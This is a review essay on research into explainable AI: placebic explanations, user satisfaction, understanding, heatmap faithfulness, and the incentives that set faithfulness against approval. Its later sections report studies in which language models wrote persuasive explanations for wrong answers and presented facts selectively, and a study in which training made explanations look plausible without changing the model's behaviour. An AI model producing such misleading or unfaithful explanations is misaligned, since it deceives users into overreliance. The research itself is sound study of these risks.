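In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tried the idea on AI recommendations. They gave 30 people a mock-up of a nutrition app and asked them to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten participants saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones and ten saw real ones. When the app asked for the mother's details, for example, the placebic version read, "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The real version described how the algorithm would use them to calculate her calorie and nutrient needs.

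On most questions about trust, the median answer was 3 out of 5 without explanations and 4 with placebic ones, and real explanations did little or no better than placebic ones. In each group that saw explanations, eight of the ten participants agreed that the explanations' scope and content were "just right". Four people in each of these groups picked the salad for lunch, while nobody in the group without explanations did.

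Eiband and colleagues had ten people in each group, so they rightly describe their results without testing them statistically. All the participants had a background in IT, and little depended on their choices. The placebic version gave an empty reason, "since it was calculated by the algorithm", but it also promised that the recommended meal would give participants the best result. Some participants mentioned this promise when they explained their choice, so it may be why people chose the salad.

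Other experiments suggest that people accept empty explanations less readily from a machine than from a person. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reviews several. Liu found that placebic explanations reduced uncertainty and increased trust when people thought a human had provided them, but not when they thought a machine had. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that placebic explanations for removing online comments made human moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators. The photocopier result may therefore depend partly on courtesy between people. However, Pias and colleagues found that users agreed with an AI classifier more often when given placebic explanations than when given none.

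*My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, tested "bogus" explanations, which are plausible but unfaithful. Participants decided whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest, with an AI prediction to help them. They leaned towards their own intuitions, and fewer of those who received bogus explanations followed the AI. A plausible explanation can apparently make people less willing to accept a prediction if it gives them something to disagree with.

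### Choosing when to claim a pension

Shymanski and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether people's satisfaction differs between informative and empty explanations. Americans can start drawing a Social Security pension at any age from 62 to 70, and waiting increases the monthly payment. People who live long therefore tend to gain by waiting, while those who die younger tend to gain by claiming early. Marriage complicates the choice, because the spouse with the smaller pension may be entitled to a benefit based on the other's pension, and that benefit stops growing at 67.

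The researchers recruited 189 people online and divided them into three groups of 63. Participants saw imaginary people with a given age, lifespan, marital status and basic pension, and chose the ages at which these people should claim their pensions to receive the most money in total. After each of ten practice scenarios, all three groups saw the best ages and how far off their choices had been. Two of the groups also saw a message from an "AI agent", which the researchers had written. The messages were placebic for one group and informative, or "actionable" in the researchers' term, for the other.

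In a scenario where a single person should wait until 70 to file, the placebic message was "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." Participants could already see that 70 was the best age, so this added nothing. The informative message gave a reason they could apply to the next scenario: the person "has a long lifespan, so they should file later to increase their monthly payments."

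Everyone then did ten test scenarios without any messages, for a bonus that shrank with each year of error. The average errors, in years, were:

| Group | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic explanations | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Informative explanations | 2.95 | 2.52 |

The informative group made significantly smaller errors in the test than the placebic group (p = .0025). Its advantage over the group without explanations was less certain (p = .073). About a third of the informative group's lead over the placebic group arose because the placebic group did worse than the group without explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. The informative group also earned significantly larger bonuses than both the placebic group (p = .0075) and the group without explanations (p = .036). The informative explanations probably helped, but modestly. Participants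 in every group could also learn from the correct answers, which may have narrowed the gap.

This fits an earlier study by the same researchers, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), which used chess puzzles. A placebic message might be "This move is the most advantageous", while an informative one might be "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Shymanski and colleagues report that people who practised with informative messages did significantly better on the test puzzles than those who practised with placebic ones.

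### What the ratings picked up

After the pension test, participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a seven-point scale. Shymanski and colleagues averaged these into three ratings of three statements each. Since a failure to find a difference does not prove that two groups are alike, they also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the averages lie within half a point of each other:

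| Rating | One of its statements | Placebic and informative groups | Correlation with test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with practice | "The practice section prepared me well for the test section." | No significant difference, equivalence not shown | −0.39 |
| Satisfaction with the agent | "I enjoyed the AI agent." | Equivalent (p = .048) | −0.07, not significant |
| Explanatory power | "The agent's explanations helped me understand the scenarios better." | No significant difference, equivalence not shown | −0.32 |

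Shymanski and colleagues conclude that users were as satisfied with empty explanations as with informative ones. This barely holds for satisfaction with the agent, since only one of three equivalence tests passed, and by a narrow margin. Only one of the three statements in that rating mentions the agent's explanations. The other two are about enjoying the agent or working with it, and a person can reasonably enjoy two agents equally but learn more from one of them.

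The rating of explanatory power is closer to what Hoffman and colleagues mean by satisfaction, because it covers whether users felt that the explanations helped them understand. The informative group gave somewhat higher ratings, but the difference was too small to be significant (p = .091) and too large to count as equivalence. Whether users noticed that one kind of explanation was better therefore remains open, and a larger experiment might show that they did.

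The study also gives little support to the idea that people are more satisfied with any explanation than with none. Shymanski and colleagues had predicted this, but satisfaction with the practice section was not significantly higher in the placebic group than in the group without explanations (p = .61). This comparison is weak evidence either way, because people who had seen no explanations could not rate them. The three groups could be compared only on the statements about the practice section, which are mostly about how well it prepared them for the test.

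The correlations are negative because people who made larger errors gave lower ratings. Two of the three ratings therefore carry some information about performance, but a correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in error, and −0.32 for about 10%. Participants had also seen their errors and bonuses during the test, before they filled in the survey, so someone who had just earned a good bonus may have rated the practice section and the explanations more favourably. Shymanski and colleagues favour this reading, arguing that the ratings reflected how well people had done more than which explanations they had received.

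If they are right, a satisfaction score reflects the user's mood as well as the quality of the explanation. Similarly, if a lender surveyed all its applicants, those who got loans would probably rate the letters more highly than those who did not. Averages over large groups could still show that one letter reads better than another, and an unusually low score would be a good reason to rewrite a letter. A high score is much less informative, because users can be satisfied with an explanation that teaches them nothing.

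The experiment also has limits. The explanations covered Social Security rules, as represented in an online calculator, not how a learned model works. Nearly all the participants were new to the subject, and Shymanski and colleagues cite evidence that experts give more reliable ratings. Someone who knew the rules might have spotted an empty message at once.

Eiband and colleagues and Shymanski and colleagues recommend that researchers compare new explanations with placebic ones as well as with none. If people rate a new method higher than no explanation, they might be responding only to the presence of an explanation. If they also rate it higher than an empty sentence of similar length, its content has probably contributed. Adding this comparison would be an easy improvement, but the story about debts would probably still pass the test. It gives the applicant something specific to believe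 and act on, so people would probably rate it much higher than "You did not meet our criteria." Shymanski and colleagues deliberately left false explanations out of their experiment, and suggest comparing them with placebic and informative ones in future work.

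## Understanding: what people can do after an explanation

An applicant who believed the story about debts might rate the letter highly and feel sure they understood the refusal. The mistake would become apparent only when the applicant tried to use the explanation. If a friend had the same income, one missed payment, a new address and no debts, the applicant would expect the lender to approve the friend, but the friend would also score 0.2 and be refused.

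*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on the field's open problems, acknowledges that XAI has no agreed account of what understanding is. A practical approach is to treat understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands the lender's model should be able to predict its decisions about other people, state the rule it follows, and act on that rule, for instance by reapplying once the move is no longer recent. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach and adds that no single ability fully captures understanding.

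One ability can exist without the others. An applicant who knows only that an income of 56,000 would have been enough can act on this without knowing the rule. A clerk who has watched hundreds of decisions may predict the next one well but struggle to explain how. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier et al., 2023) distinguishes knowing how to do or decide something from knowing that something is the case, and notes that either can be shallow or deep. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that a person may be able to reproduce what a model does without understanding it.

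Researchers most often test whether people can predict an AI system's decisions, because predictions are easy to score. In forward simulation, a person studies some of the system's decisions and then predicts what it will decide in new cases. Mayne and colleagues tested self-explanations in much the same way, but with language models instead of people making the predictions.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

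Being able to do these things is different from feeling that one understands. Rozenblit and Keil showed in 2002 that people overestimate how well they understand everyday objects such as zips and can openers, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood the way 48 items work. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than they had before.

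The illusion is strongest for how things work. According to *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004), adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses one possible reason, that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. A loan officer who uses a credit score every day could easily make the same mistake.

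*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining something unrelated also lowers people's ratings of their own understanding. The fall in ratings may therefore not come entirely from discovering a particular gap. Trying to explain anything may make people more modest about what they know in general.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion among XAI users in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*. Participants played private lenders on a crowd-lending website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. Colours showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the prediction, according to SHAP. The model was a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees. Participants could also view other requests and try out invented borrowers.

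They rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A rating of 1 meant that they could name the features the model used, and 4 meant that they knew which features mattered more than others. A rating of 7 meant that they also knew how much each value counted and how the features interacted. After exploring the explanations, they wrote a description of how the model worked, took a test of eight questions, and saw their results, rating themselves again after each step. Forty people did this over a video call with a moderator, and 107 did it online by themselves. These were the average ratings:

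| Time of rating | With a moderator | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing a description | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Participants with a moderator answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly on average, and those online answered 2.66. Guessing would have produced about 1.86, so people had learned something, but less than their ratings implied. The ratings fell when people saw their test results, but not when they took the test. Writing a description lowered the ratings significantly only in the moderated group, whose members spent longer on it.

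Most of this confidence was there before the explanations. The online participants averaged 4.33 before they saw any explanation, and exploring the SHAP colours added less than half a point, some of which may have come from the extra time with the table. No comparison group took the test without explanations, and almost anyone who gets five of eight questions wrong will think less of their understanding. The experiment is better evidence that self-ratings are unreliable than that SHAP makes people overconfident.

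Six participants in the study thought aloud as they worked, and some made the mistake of building general rules from a few memorable cases. One concluded, for example, that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk. Such rules could miss the effect of another feature, such as gender. SHAP explains one prediction at a time, and in a random forest the same fact can count differently for different borrowers. Users therefore have to work out for themselves how far each explanation generalises.

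People can also underestimate what they have learned. *Better Together?* (2024) cites earlier research in which "white-box" explanations, which give a lot of information about the model, improved people's scores on tests of understanding but lowered their ratings of their own understanding. This may be because seeing more of a model makes people notice how much of it remains unexplained.

### Heatmaps of known accuracy

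Chromik and colleagues gave every participant the same kind of explanation, so they could not tell whether a more faithful one would have helped. Baer and colleagues tested this by giving people explanations at four levels of faithfulness and measuring how well they could predict the AI's decisions.

Baer and colleagues invented both the data and the AI, which was a rule they had chosen rather than a trained model. They did this because nobody would have known what a perfectly faithful explanation of a real model looked like. With real data, participants might also have guessed the answers from what they already knew, as people can when the task is to recognise birds or dogs.

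Each example was a curve of 200 points that rose and fell at random. The researchers added a peak or a valley, 30 points wide, at a random position. The AI assigned curves with an added peak to Class A and those with an added valley to Class B. The random part of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to find by eye.

A heatmap over the curve highlighted the region that the AI had supposedly used. It did not show whether the region held a peak or a valley, or which class each shape indicated, so participants had to work out the rule from the curve under the highlight. Baer and colleagues varied the heatmap's faithfulness by sliding the highlight to one side, so that it overlapped the true feature by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The colours and general appearance stayed the same, so an inaccurate heatmap looked no worse than an accurate one.

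The researchers recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and assigned each to one level. Participants predicted the class of 20 practice curves and saw the AI's answer after each. They then predicted 20 test curves without seeing the answers, though they still had the heatmaps. Someone who guessed would be right half the time. These were the results:

| Overlap with the true feature | Participants | Average test accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the correct rule |
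|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

### A threshold or a floor

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, by .146 and .165. It fell significantly between 85% and 70%, by .081. Between 70% and 55% it fell by only .019, and the researchers could rule out a fall as large as .10, or two more errors in the 20 test trials. They conclude that a threshold probably lies between 100% and 70%, below which making an explanation worse does little further harm.

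But accuracy had little room left to fall. At 70% overlap, participants were only .044 above chance, so a further drop of .10 would have meant doing worse than guessing. The estimated drops from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% were also similar, at .066 and .081. A steady decline that stops at chance would produce much the same numbers as a threshold. Either way, a heatmap that still covered most of the feature was almost useless for prediction.

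Although 70% of the highlight was still in the right place, the sideways shift cut off one side of a peak and took in some of the random curve beside it. A participant might see a slope instead of a peak, and because the direction of the shift was random, the slope could rise or fall for the same class.

The comparison between 100% and 85% faithfulness was inconclusive. The average was .066 lower at 85%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of .148 to a rise of .017. A small loss of faithfulness might therefore lead people to make about three extra errors in 20, or none. Baer and colleagues note that real XAI methods could plausibly differ by this much, so developers who improve a method's faithfulness from 85% to 100% cannot assume that its users will understand more.

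### Who learned the rule

Participants who saw fully correct heatmaps tended either to do very well or to stay near chance, a split that the average doesn't show. Of the 51, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, which someone guessing would do about six times in a thousand. Many of the other 28 scored close to chance. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Less faithful heatmaps therefore reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

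Baer and colleagues cannot say why so many people failed with a perfect explanation. Some may not have tried hard, which is difficult to check online. Others may not have known what to do with a heatmap. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across all four groups described only the highlighted areas, not the curve underneath. Only six of them had fully correct heatmaps, so this explains a small part of the problem.

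Answers to the same question showed that some people predicted well without naming the correct rule. Of the 23 who predicted well with fully correct heatmaps, only 12 named the rule about peaks and valleys. Nine named a wrong pattern and two found none. Participants may have learned to associate a shape with a class without being able to put it into words. Short written answers are also hard to classify, and the two researchers who coded them initially disagreed on 27 of the 200. Still, all 23 would have passed a test of understanding based only on predictions, including the 11 who would have failed one based only on descriptions.

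When the heatmap was fully correct, 12 of the 14 people who could name the rule also predicted well. At 85% overlap, only 8 of the 17 who named the rule got 16 or more right. Baer and colleagues suggest that some people may have received too much credit for briefly mentioning "peaks". They may instead have known the rule but been unable to apply it reliably, because the heatmap pointed slightly to one side of the feature. Participants needed the heatmap during the test, so their scores reflect both what they had learned and how well each new heatmap guided them.

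Their feeling of understanding was a poor guide to either ability. Baer and colleagues asked participants to rate statements adapted from Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works. This fell only to 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55% overlap, although hardly any participants at these levels could name the rule and their average accuracy was close to chance. They had seen the AI's answer after every practice trial, so they could have noticed that their predictions were often wrong. Chromik and colleagues' participants did lower their ratings when they saw a final score, perhaps because a final score is harder to overlook than feedback on one trial at a time.

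Self-ratings were somewhat more informative when the heatmaps were fully correct. In that group, the five ratings correlated with test accuracy at .28 to .43, while most correlations in the other groups were close to zero. Even with correct heatmaps, the ratings were almost unrelated to accuracy among people who scored below .80. These were exploratory comparisons in small groups, but they suggest that developers have particular reason to be wary of self-ratings when an explanation may be unfaithful.

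### Limits of the invented AI

Baer and colleagues invented the AI, which gave them exact control but made the task unusually simple. The AI followed one rule about one region of a curve, while real models usually combine many features. Real explanations can also be wrong in ways other than pointing slightly to one side, such as highlighting several irrelevant regions or consistently favouring one kind of feature. The 85% and 70% figures measure overlap with a known region, so they can't be converted into scores on the deletion tests developers normally use.

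Everyone in the experiment had a heatmap, so the results cannot show whether the inaccurate heatmaps misled people or gave them nothing useful. A group without heatmaps would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

The invented AI was also always right. A faithful explanation of a real model may reveal that it relies on something irrelevant, as LIME did with the newsgroup classifier. Noticing this is an important part of understanding, but people may not notice it. In *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), participants judged systems that answered questions about images incorrectly. Their median rating of the systems' competence was 1 without explanations and 2 with them. Both ratings were low, but a failing system's explanations should not have made it seem more capable.

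### Faithfulness scores and real classifiers

Experiments with real models have found a weaker connection between faithfulness and understanding. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) compared six feature attribution methods on three image tasks, with 723 participants after screening. Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, and most of them also saw heatmaps. They then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps, so they had to learn something they could apply without help. They repeated this process twice.

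In one task, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. It misclassified half of the images that participants saw, so recognising the animal did not help them predict its answer. After the third round of study, people who had seen no heatmaps predicted the classifier's answer correctly 62.9% of the time. Those who had seen heatmaps from GradCAM, one of the methods that passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test, did so 84.1% of the time. The heatmaps had evidently helped many of them discover that the classifier was using the background.

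The benefit was smaller in a second task, which used two families of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. Three of the six methods were significantly better than no explanation. In the third task, a classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and no method helped people predict when it would do so.

Colin and colleagues then checked whether the more faithful methods were also more useful. Faithfulness scores from a deletion test did not predict which methods helped people. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative, and some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful.

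Colin and colleagues' explanation is that a heatmap shows which part of an image a classifier relies on, but not what about that part matters. With huskies and wolves, a highlight on the snow is enough to suggest the rule. With foxes, a highlight on the ears doesn't show whether the classifier is responding to their shape, size or something else, and the ears of the two species look much alike. In support of this, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more similar. On this account, more faithful fox heatmaps would not have helped, because heatmaps do not provide the kind of information that was missing.

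Other comparisons of real methods have had similar results. According to Baer and colleagues, a 2021 study by Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between automatic scores and how well people classified images with an AI's help. In 2026, Kares and colleagues compared three kinds of saliency map using users' ratings, tests of understanding and mathematical measures, and found that the best kind depended on the evaluation method.

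These results do not show that faithfulness is unimportant. Real methods differ in many ways, so a more faithful heatmap may also be more cluttered. The differences in faithfulness are often small, and deletion may not measure them accurately. Baer and colleagues avoided these problems by changing only the position of the highlight, and found a clear effect once the change was large enough. Taken together, the two sets of results most likely mean that large losses of faithfulness damage understanding, but small differences in a faithfulness score are a poor basis for choosing an explanation for users.

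There is less evidence about how people act on explanations. The pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues suggests that informative explanations can improve later decisions, but it did not involve a learned model. Incorrect explanations can do lasting harm. In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, described by Baer and colleagues, people who classified architectural styles with an AI that gave incorrect explanations later did worse at the task on their own. A user who trusts such an explanation could misunderstand both the subject and the AI.

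In Baer and colleagues' task, hardly anyone learned the rule without a heatmap that was at least mostly faithful. Yet over half of those with a perfect heatmap did not learn to predict the AI well. The heatmap resembles a refusal letter that gives "length of residence" as the reason. The letter names the right factor, but the applicant still has to work out that the residence was too short. Listing the factor's exact weight would make the letter more faithful, but might not make this easier to see.

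## Whether faithfulness and satisfaction conflict

Most researchers want explanations to be faithful and satisfying at once. Paterakis and colleagues, for instance, define explainability so that an explanation must be both accurate and easy to understand. The dilemma of XAI is the worry that for some systems nobody can provide both, and that makers who listen to their users will give up accuracy. The argument has five steps:

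1. People prefer explanations that are short, familiar and fluent.
2. What a large model computes need not be any of these.
3. Some decisions therefore have no explanation that is both faithful and satisfying.
4. Users can see how satisfying an explanation is, but not how faithful it is.
5. Explanation methods chosen by user approval will therefore drift away from the truth.

### The loan letters on two scales

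If faithfulness and satisfaction were opposites, each of the lender's four explanations would do well on one and badly on the other. They are more mixed than that:

| Explanation | Faithfulness | Likely satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| The full list of weights | Complete | Low for most applicants, high for an auditor |
| "We would have approved you without the recent move" | Accurate but partial | High |
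| "Your debts are high for your income" | None | High |
| "You did not meet our criteria" | True but empty | Low |

The last column is an educated guess, since the lender is invented. But the table includes every combination of high and low, so faithfulness and satisfaction can vary independently.

The empty sentence also shows that an explanation can be true without being faithful in any useful sense. It names no factors for a tester to delete, and reading it would not let an observer predict the lender's decisions about anyone else. A maker's promise only to avoid falsehoods therefore guarantees very little about whether its explanations will be faithful.

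Even if faithfulness and satisfaction vary independently in an easy case, such as a model with three terms, that doesn't refute the dilemma. They could still be impossible to combine in harder cases.

### Short explanations of large models

People tend to prefer short explanations that fit what they already believe, although they don't always like the shortest one best. The computations in large models are almost certainly neither short nor familiar, but every decision may still have an explanation that is both faithful and satisfying, because an explanation need not resemble the computation it explains. For example, "We would have approved you without the recent move" could be just as short and true if a network with a billion parameters had made the decision.

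The argument needs the stronger claim that for some decisions, every short and true statement is unsatisfying. Such decisions probably exist. Suppose another lender scores applicants on 3,000 details of their spending, and refuses someone because of thousands of tiny deductions, none larger than a hundredth of the shortfall. Naming the largest deduction would be accurate, but reversing it would leave the applicant far below the pass mark. A counterfactual would have to change at least a hundred details. "Thousands of small things counted against you" is short and faithful, but most applicants would find it hardly better than the empty sentence.

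Short explanations of complex models also tend to hold for only one case. In an example from *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026), LIME would give different weights for two applicants, Steve and Stacey. If Steve tells Stacey what he learned from his explanation, he may mislead her even though the explanation was accurate for him.

Nobody knows how often a decision has no explanation that is both faithful and satisfying. A researcher would have to rule out every kind of explanation to prove that none exists. Colin and colleagues' heatmaps failed to explain the fox classifier, for example, but a counterfactual image with differently shaped ears might have worked.

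### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

The rest of the argument depends on whether users can tell a good explanation from one that only looks good. Researchers can test part of this by asking language models to argue for wrong answers. If readers could recognize these explanations as bad, the explanations should not make the wrong answers more convincing.

Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, took 500 multiple-choice questions about common sense and chose for each a wrong answer that was only slightly worse than the right one. When one question asked what the government sometimes has too much of, GPT-3.5 argued that the answer was "definitely" trouble. Paid annotators rated how convincing each wrong answer was, as 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading an explanation. GPT-4's explanations raised the average from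 2.96 to 3.53, while those from Claude and GPT-3.5 raised it by no more than 0.1. All three increases were statistically significant, but the size of GPT-4's effect is uncertain. The ratings before any explanation ranged from 2.96 to 3.74, a wider gap than the effect itself, although the wrong answers were apparently the same each time.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, used right answers as well as wrong ones. They took 100 questions from two sets, one about social situations and one about general common sense. For a right and a wrong answer to each question, GPT-4o wrote one argument in favour and one against. People then rated how plausible the answer was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), with five ratings for each answer in each condition and 3,000 in total. These were the averages:

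| Question set | Answer | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | Right | 4.10 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social | Wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| General | Right | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| General | Wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Arguments in favour raised the plausibility ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but, more surprisingly, lowered those of right answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that people expect others to say no more than they need to, so an argument for something obvious makes them wonder whether it is obvious after all. Together, these effects reduced the gap between right and wrong answers from nearly two points to about one. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so some of this change could reflect different raters. But within the new ratings alone, the plausibility of a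 wrong answer differed by close to a full point depending on whether the argument was for or against it.

These were questions about everyday life, on which ordinary people are as expert as anyone. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, used harder material, taken from a standard test of language models that covers subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. Each of their 205 participants saw 40 questions with an AI's answer and an explanation of two to five sentences. The answer was wrong in 30 of the 40. The researchers had dropped the explanations that seemed least trustworthy, so participants saw a persuasive selection. For each question they rated their trust in the answer from 1 to 7 and indicated what their rating was based on:

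| Basis for the rating | Share of ratings, wrong answers | Share of ratings, right answers | Average trust, wrong answers | Average trust, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% | 64.5% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Their own knowledge | 19.9% | 24.6% | 4.47 | 5.76 |

People who relied on the explanation trusted wrong answers almost exactly as much as right ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that such users cannot detect errors when the explanation is persuasive. However, the result is partly built into the comparison, because anyone who recognised an error would probably have said they relied on their own knowledge. Every answer also came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much less people would have trusted the wrong answers without one. Its most useful result may be that people had only the explanation to go on about two-thirds of the time.

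Participants also trusted wrong answers most when the explanation cited studies or statistics in a neutral tone. Flattery and emotional appeals were generally less effective than a neutral tone. The participants were evidently looking for signs of expertise, which is sensible, but a language model can produce those signs as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one.

Herrewijnen and colleagues cite all three papers as evidence about self-explanations, but the papers don't directly test these, because the researchers chose the answers and had the models argue for them. A model explaining its own mistake might hedge more or reveal the mistake. It would still be writing fluent text in support of an answer, so the risk probably carries over, but these experiments don't measure it. They also measure whether people can spot a wrong answer, not whether they can spot an unfaithful explanation.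 A faithful account of a mistake would give the reader a chance to notice it, whereas an invented reason might hide it.

Fan and colleagues found, however, that trust in wrong answers was about a point lower on easy questions than on hard ones, and that it gradually fell when participants kept noticing errors. The claim that users can see only how well an explanation satisfies them therefore applies best to people who don't know the subject and never find out whether the answer was right, and these are often the people who most need an explanation.

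### Acceptance and better decisions

People who rate a wrong answer as trustworthy might still check it before acting. The practical danger is overreliance, or accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues gave people help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The help improved people's decisions. Adding explanations didn't improve them further, but made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

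In 2020, Buçinca and colleagues found that common ways of testing explanations, asking people to predict the AI's output and to rate their trust and preference, did not predict how well people made decisions with an AI's help. Ajwani and colleagues count both papers among the mixed results for explanation methods that predate language models.

Explanations can improve a user's decisions in an experiment while also increasing overreliance, the acceptance of wrong answers. Suppose an AI system is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Without explanations, a user accepts 64 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong yes-or-no answer leaves the right one, so the user decides correctly in 64 + 10 = 74 cases. Explanations then make the user more willing to accept any answer, and the user accepts 72 right answers and 14 wrong ones. Correct decisions rise to 72 + 6 = 78,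 but overreliance also rises, from 10 cases to 14. The user would have made 80 correct decisions by accepting every answer without reading the explanations.

Researchers who looked only at average accuracy would conclude that the explanations improved it by four points. They can avoid this mistake by reporting how often people accept right and wrong answers separately, and by checking whether the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that explanations rarely produce this joint improvement, and that they help only when they let the user verify the answer. For example, a user can check an explained route through a maze by tracing it. Most explanations of medical predictions don't allow such a check, because knowing which factors the model weighed isn't enough to tell whether the prediction is right.

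### Approval as a target

The last step of the argument is that methods chosen by user approval will drift away from the truth. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by developing explanations for approval and tracking their faithfulness. The closest evidence comes from *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, in which Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained image classifiers to produce explanations that people would find plausible.

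Their classifiers had to recognise items of clothing pasted onto photographs. The researchers added misleading clues, such as a coloured square in one corner that matched the type of clothing in up to 95% of the training images. A network could learn to rely on the square instead of the clothing. To discourage this, they marked the region containing the clothing and penalised the network whenever its saliency map gave importance to anything outside that region.

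The maps improved much more than the networks did. The share of importance that fell on the clothing rose by up to 14 percentage points on average. When the researchers tested the networks with the link between the clues and the clothing broken, accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points, so the networks must still have relied heavily on the clues. Another method raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points by changing the training images instead of the explanations, adding images that showed only the clothing.

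In one case, the researchers combined several methods on the images with the coloured square. The maps moved onto the clothing and the network relied on it more, but the maps scored lower on tests of faithfulness than before. Dembinsky and colleagues think that the explanations had changed more than the network's behaviour. They relate this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it a target.

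The images here were artificial, and the target was a region marked by the researchers rather than users' approval, but the mechanism doesn't depend on either condition. Any training that rewards how an explanation looks can succeed by changing only how it looks. Language models may be especially vulnerable because developers already train them to write helpful and coherent answers.

Explanations need not drift away from faithfulness. A maker can test for faithfulness as well as approval, and regulators can require it. Babic and colleagues warn that people who discover an explanation was unfaithful lose faith in the whole system, so approval may also fall later. But an applicant with a single refusal letter may never find out that the explanation was unfaithful.

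The dilemma is therefore most convincing as an argument about incentives. For many decisions, a maker can probably find an explanation that is both faithful and satisfying with some effort. But a maker who looks only at ratings has no reason to make that effort, because the story about debts would be rated just as highly.

### Leaving things out

The most obvious way to satisfy people without deceiving them is to leave things out but say nothing false. The counterfactual about the recent move is an example, and people do this all the time when they explain themselves.

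But true statements can also mislead. Annotators rated GPT-4's explanations of wrong answers 4.68 out of 5 on average for factual correctness. Ajwani and colleagues used another language model to look for persuasive techniques in these explanations, and it labeled 67% as presenting facts selectively and 79% as choosing evidence selectively. The model's labels may not be reliable, but they suggest how an explanation can support a wrong answer with few factual errors.

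The lender could do the same by mentioning only income. The applicant might then spend a year looking for better-paid work when staying at the same address would have been enough. A stricter rule would be to leave out only what would not change the applicant's next step, but the lender would then have to know what the applicant can do and wants to do.

### Using simpler models

Rudin recommends readable models, which are their own explanations, so the explanations cannot be unfaithful. Babic and colleagues support using such models where they work, but many systems have no readable alternative, and companies with leading models have little interest in replacing them.

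Even with a readable model, someone has to choose which part to show applicants. But an auditor can check that choice against the model, which is much harder with a neural network.

### Asking whether the answer makes sense

Other researchers would rather give up some detail about the model. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose "Explanatory AI". In their example, a system recommends changing a medication dose and supports this with SHAP scores, such as +0.12 for age and +0.15 for kidney function. The scores concern how the algorithm decided, but practitioners want to know why the change makes sense for this patient. Explanatory AI would use a language model to explain this using medical reasoning and the patient's circumstances. Where appropriate, it would put "contextual plausibility" ahead of exhaustive detail about the algorithm.

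Meske and colleagues intend this approach to complement existing XAI, not replace it, and they acknowledge that someone must keep the explanations faithful and medically valid. They interviewed six nursing staff and six AI experts, which can show what practitioners say they need but not whether this approach would improve their decisions. The main danger is that a language model can also justify a wrong dose. Fan and colleagues found that medicine was among the subjects in which people were most vulnerable to persuasive explanations of wrong answers.

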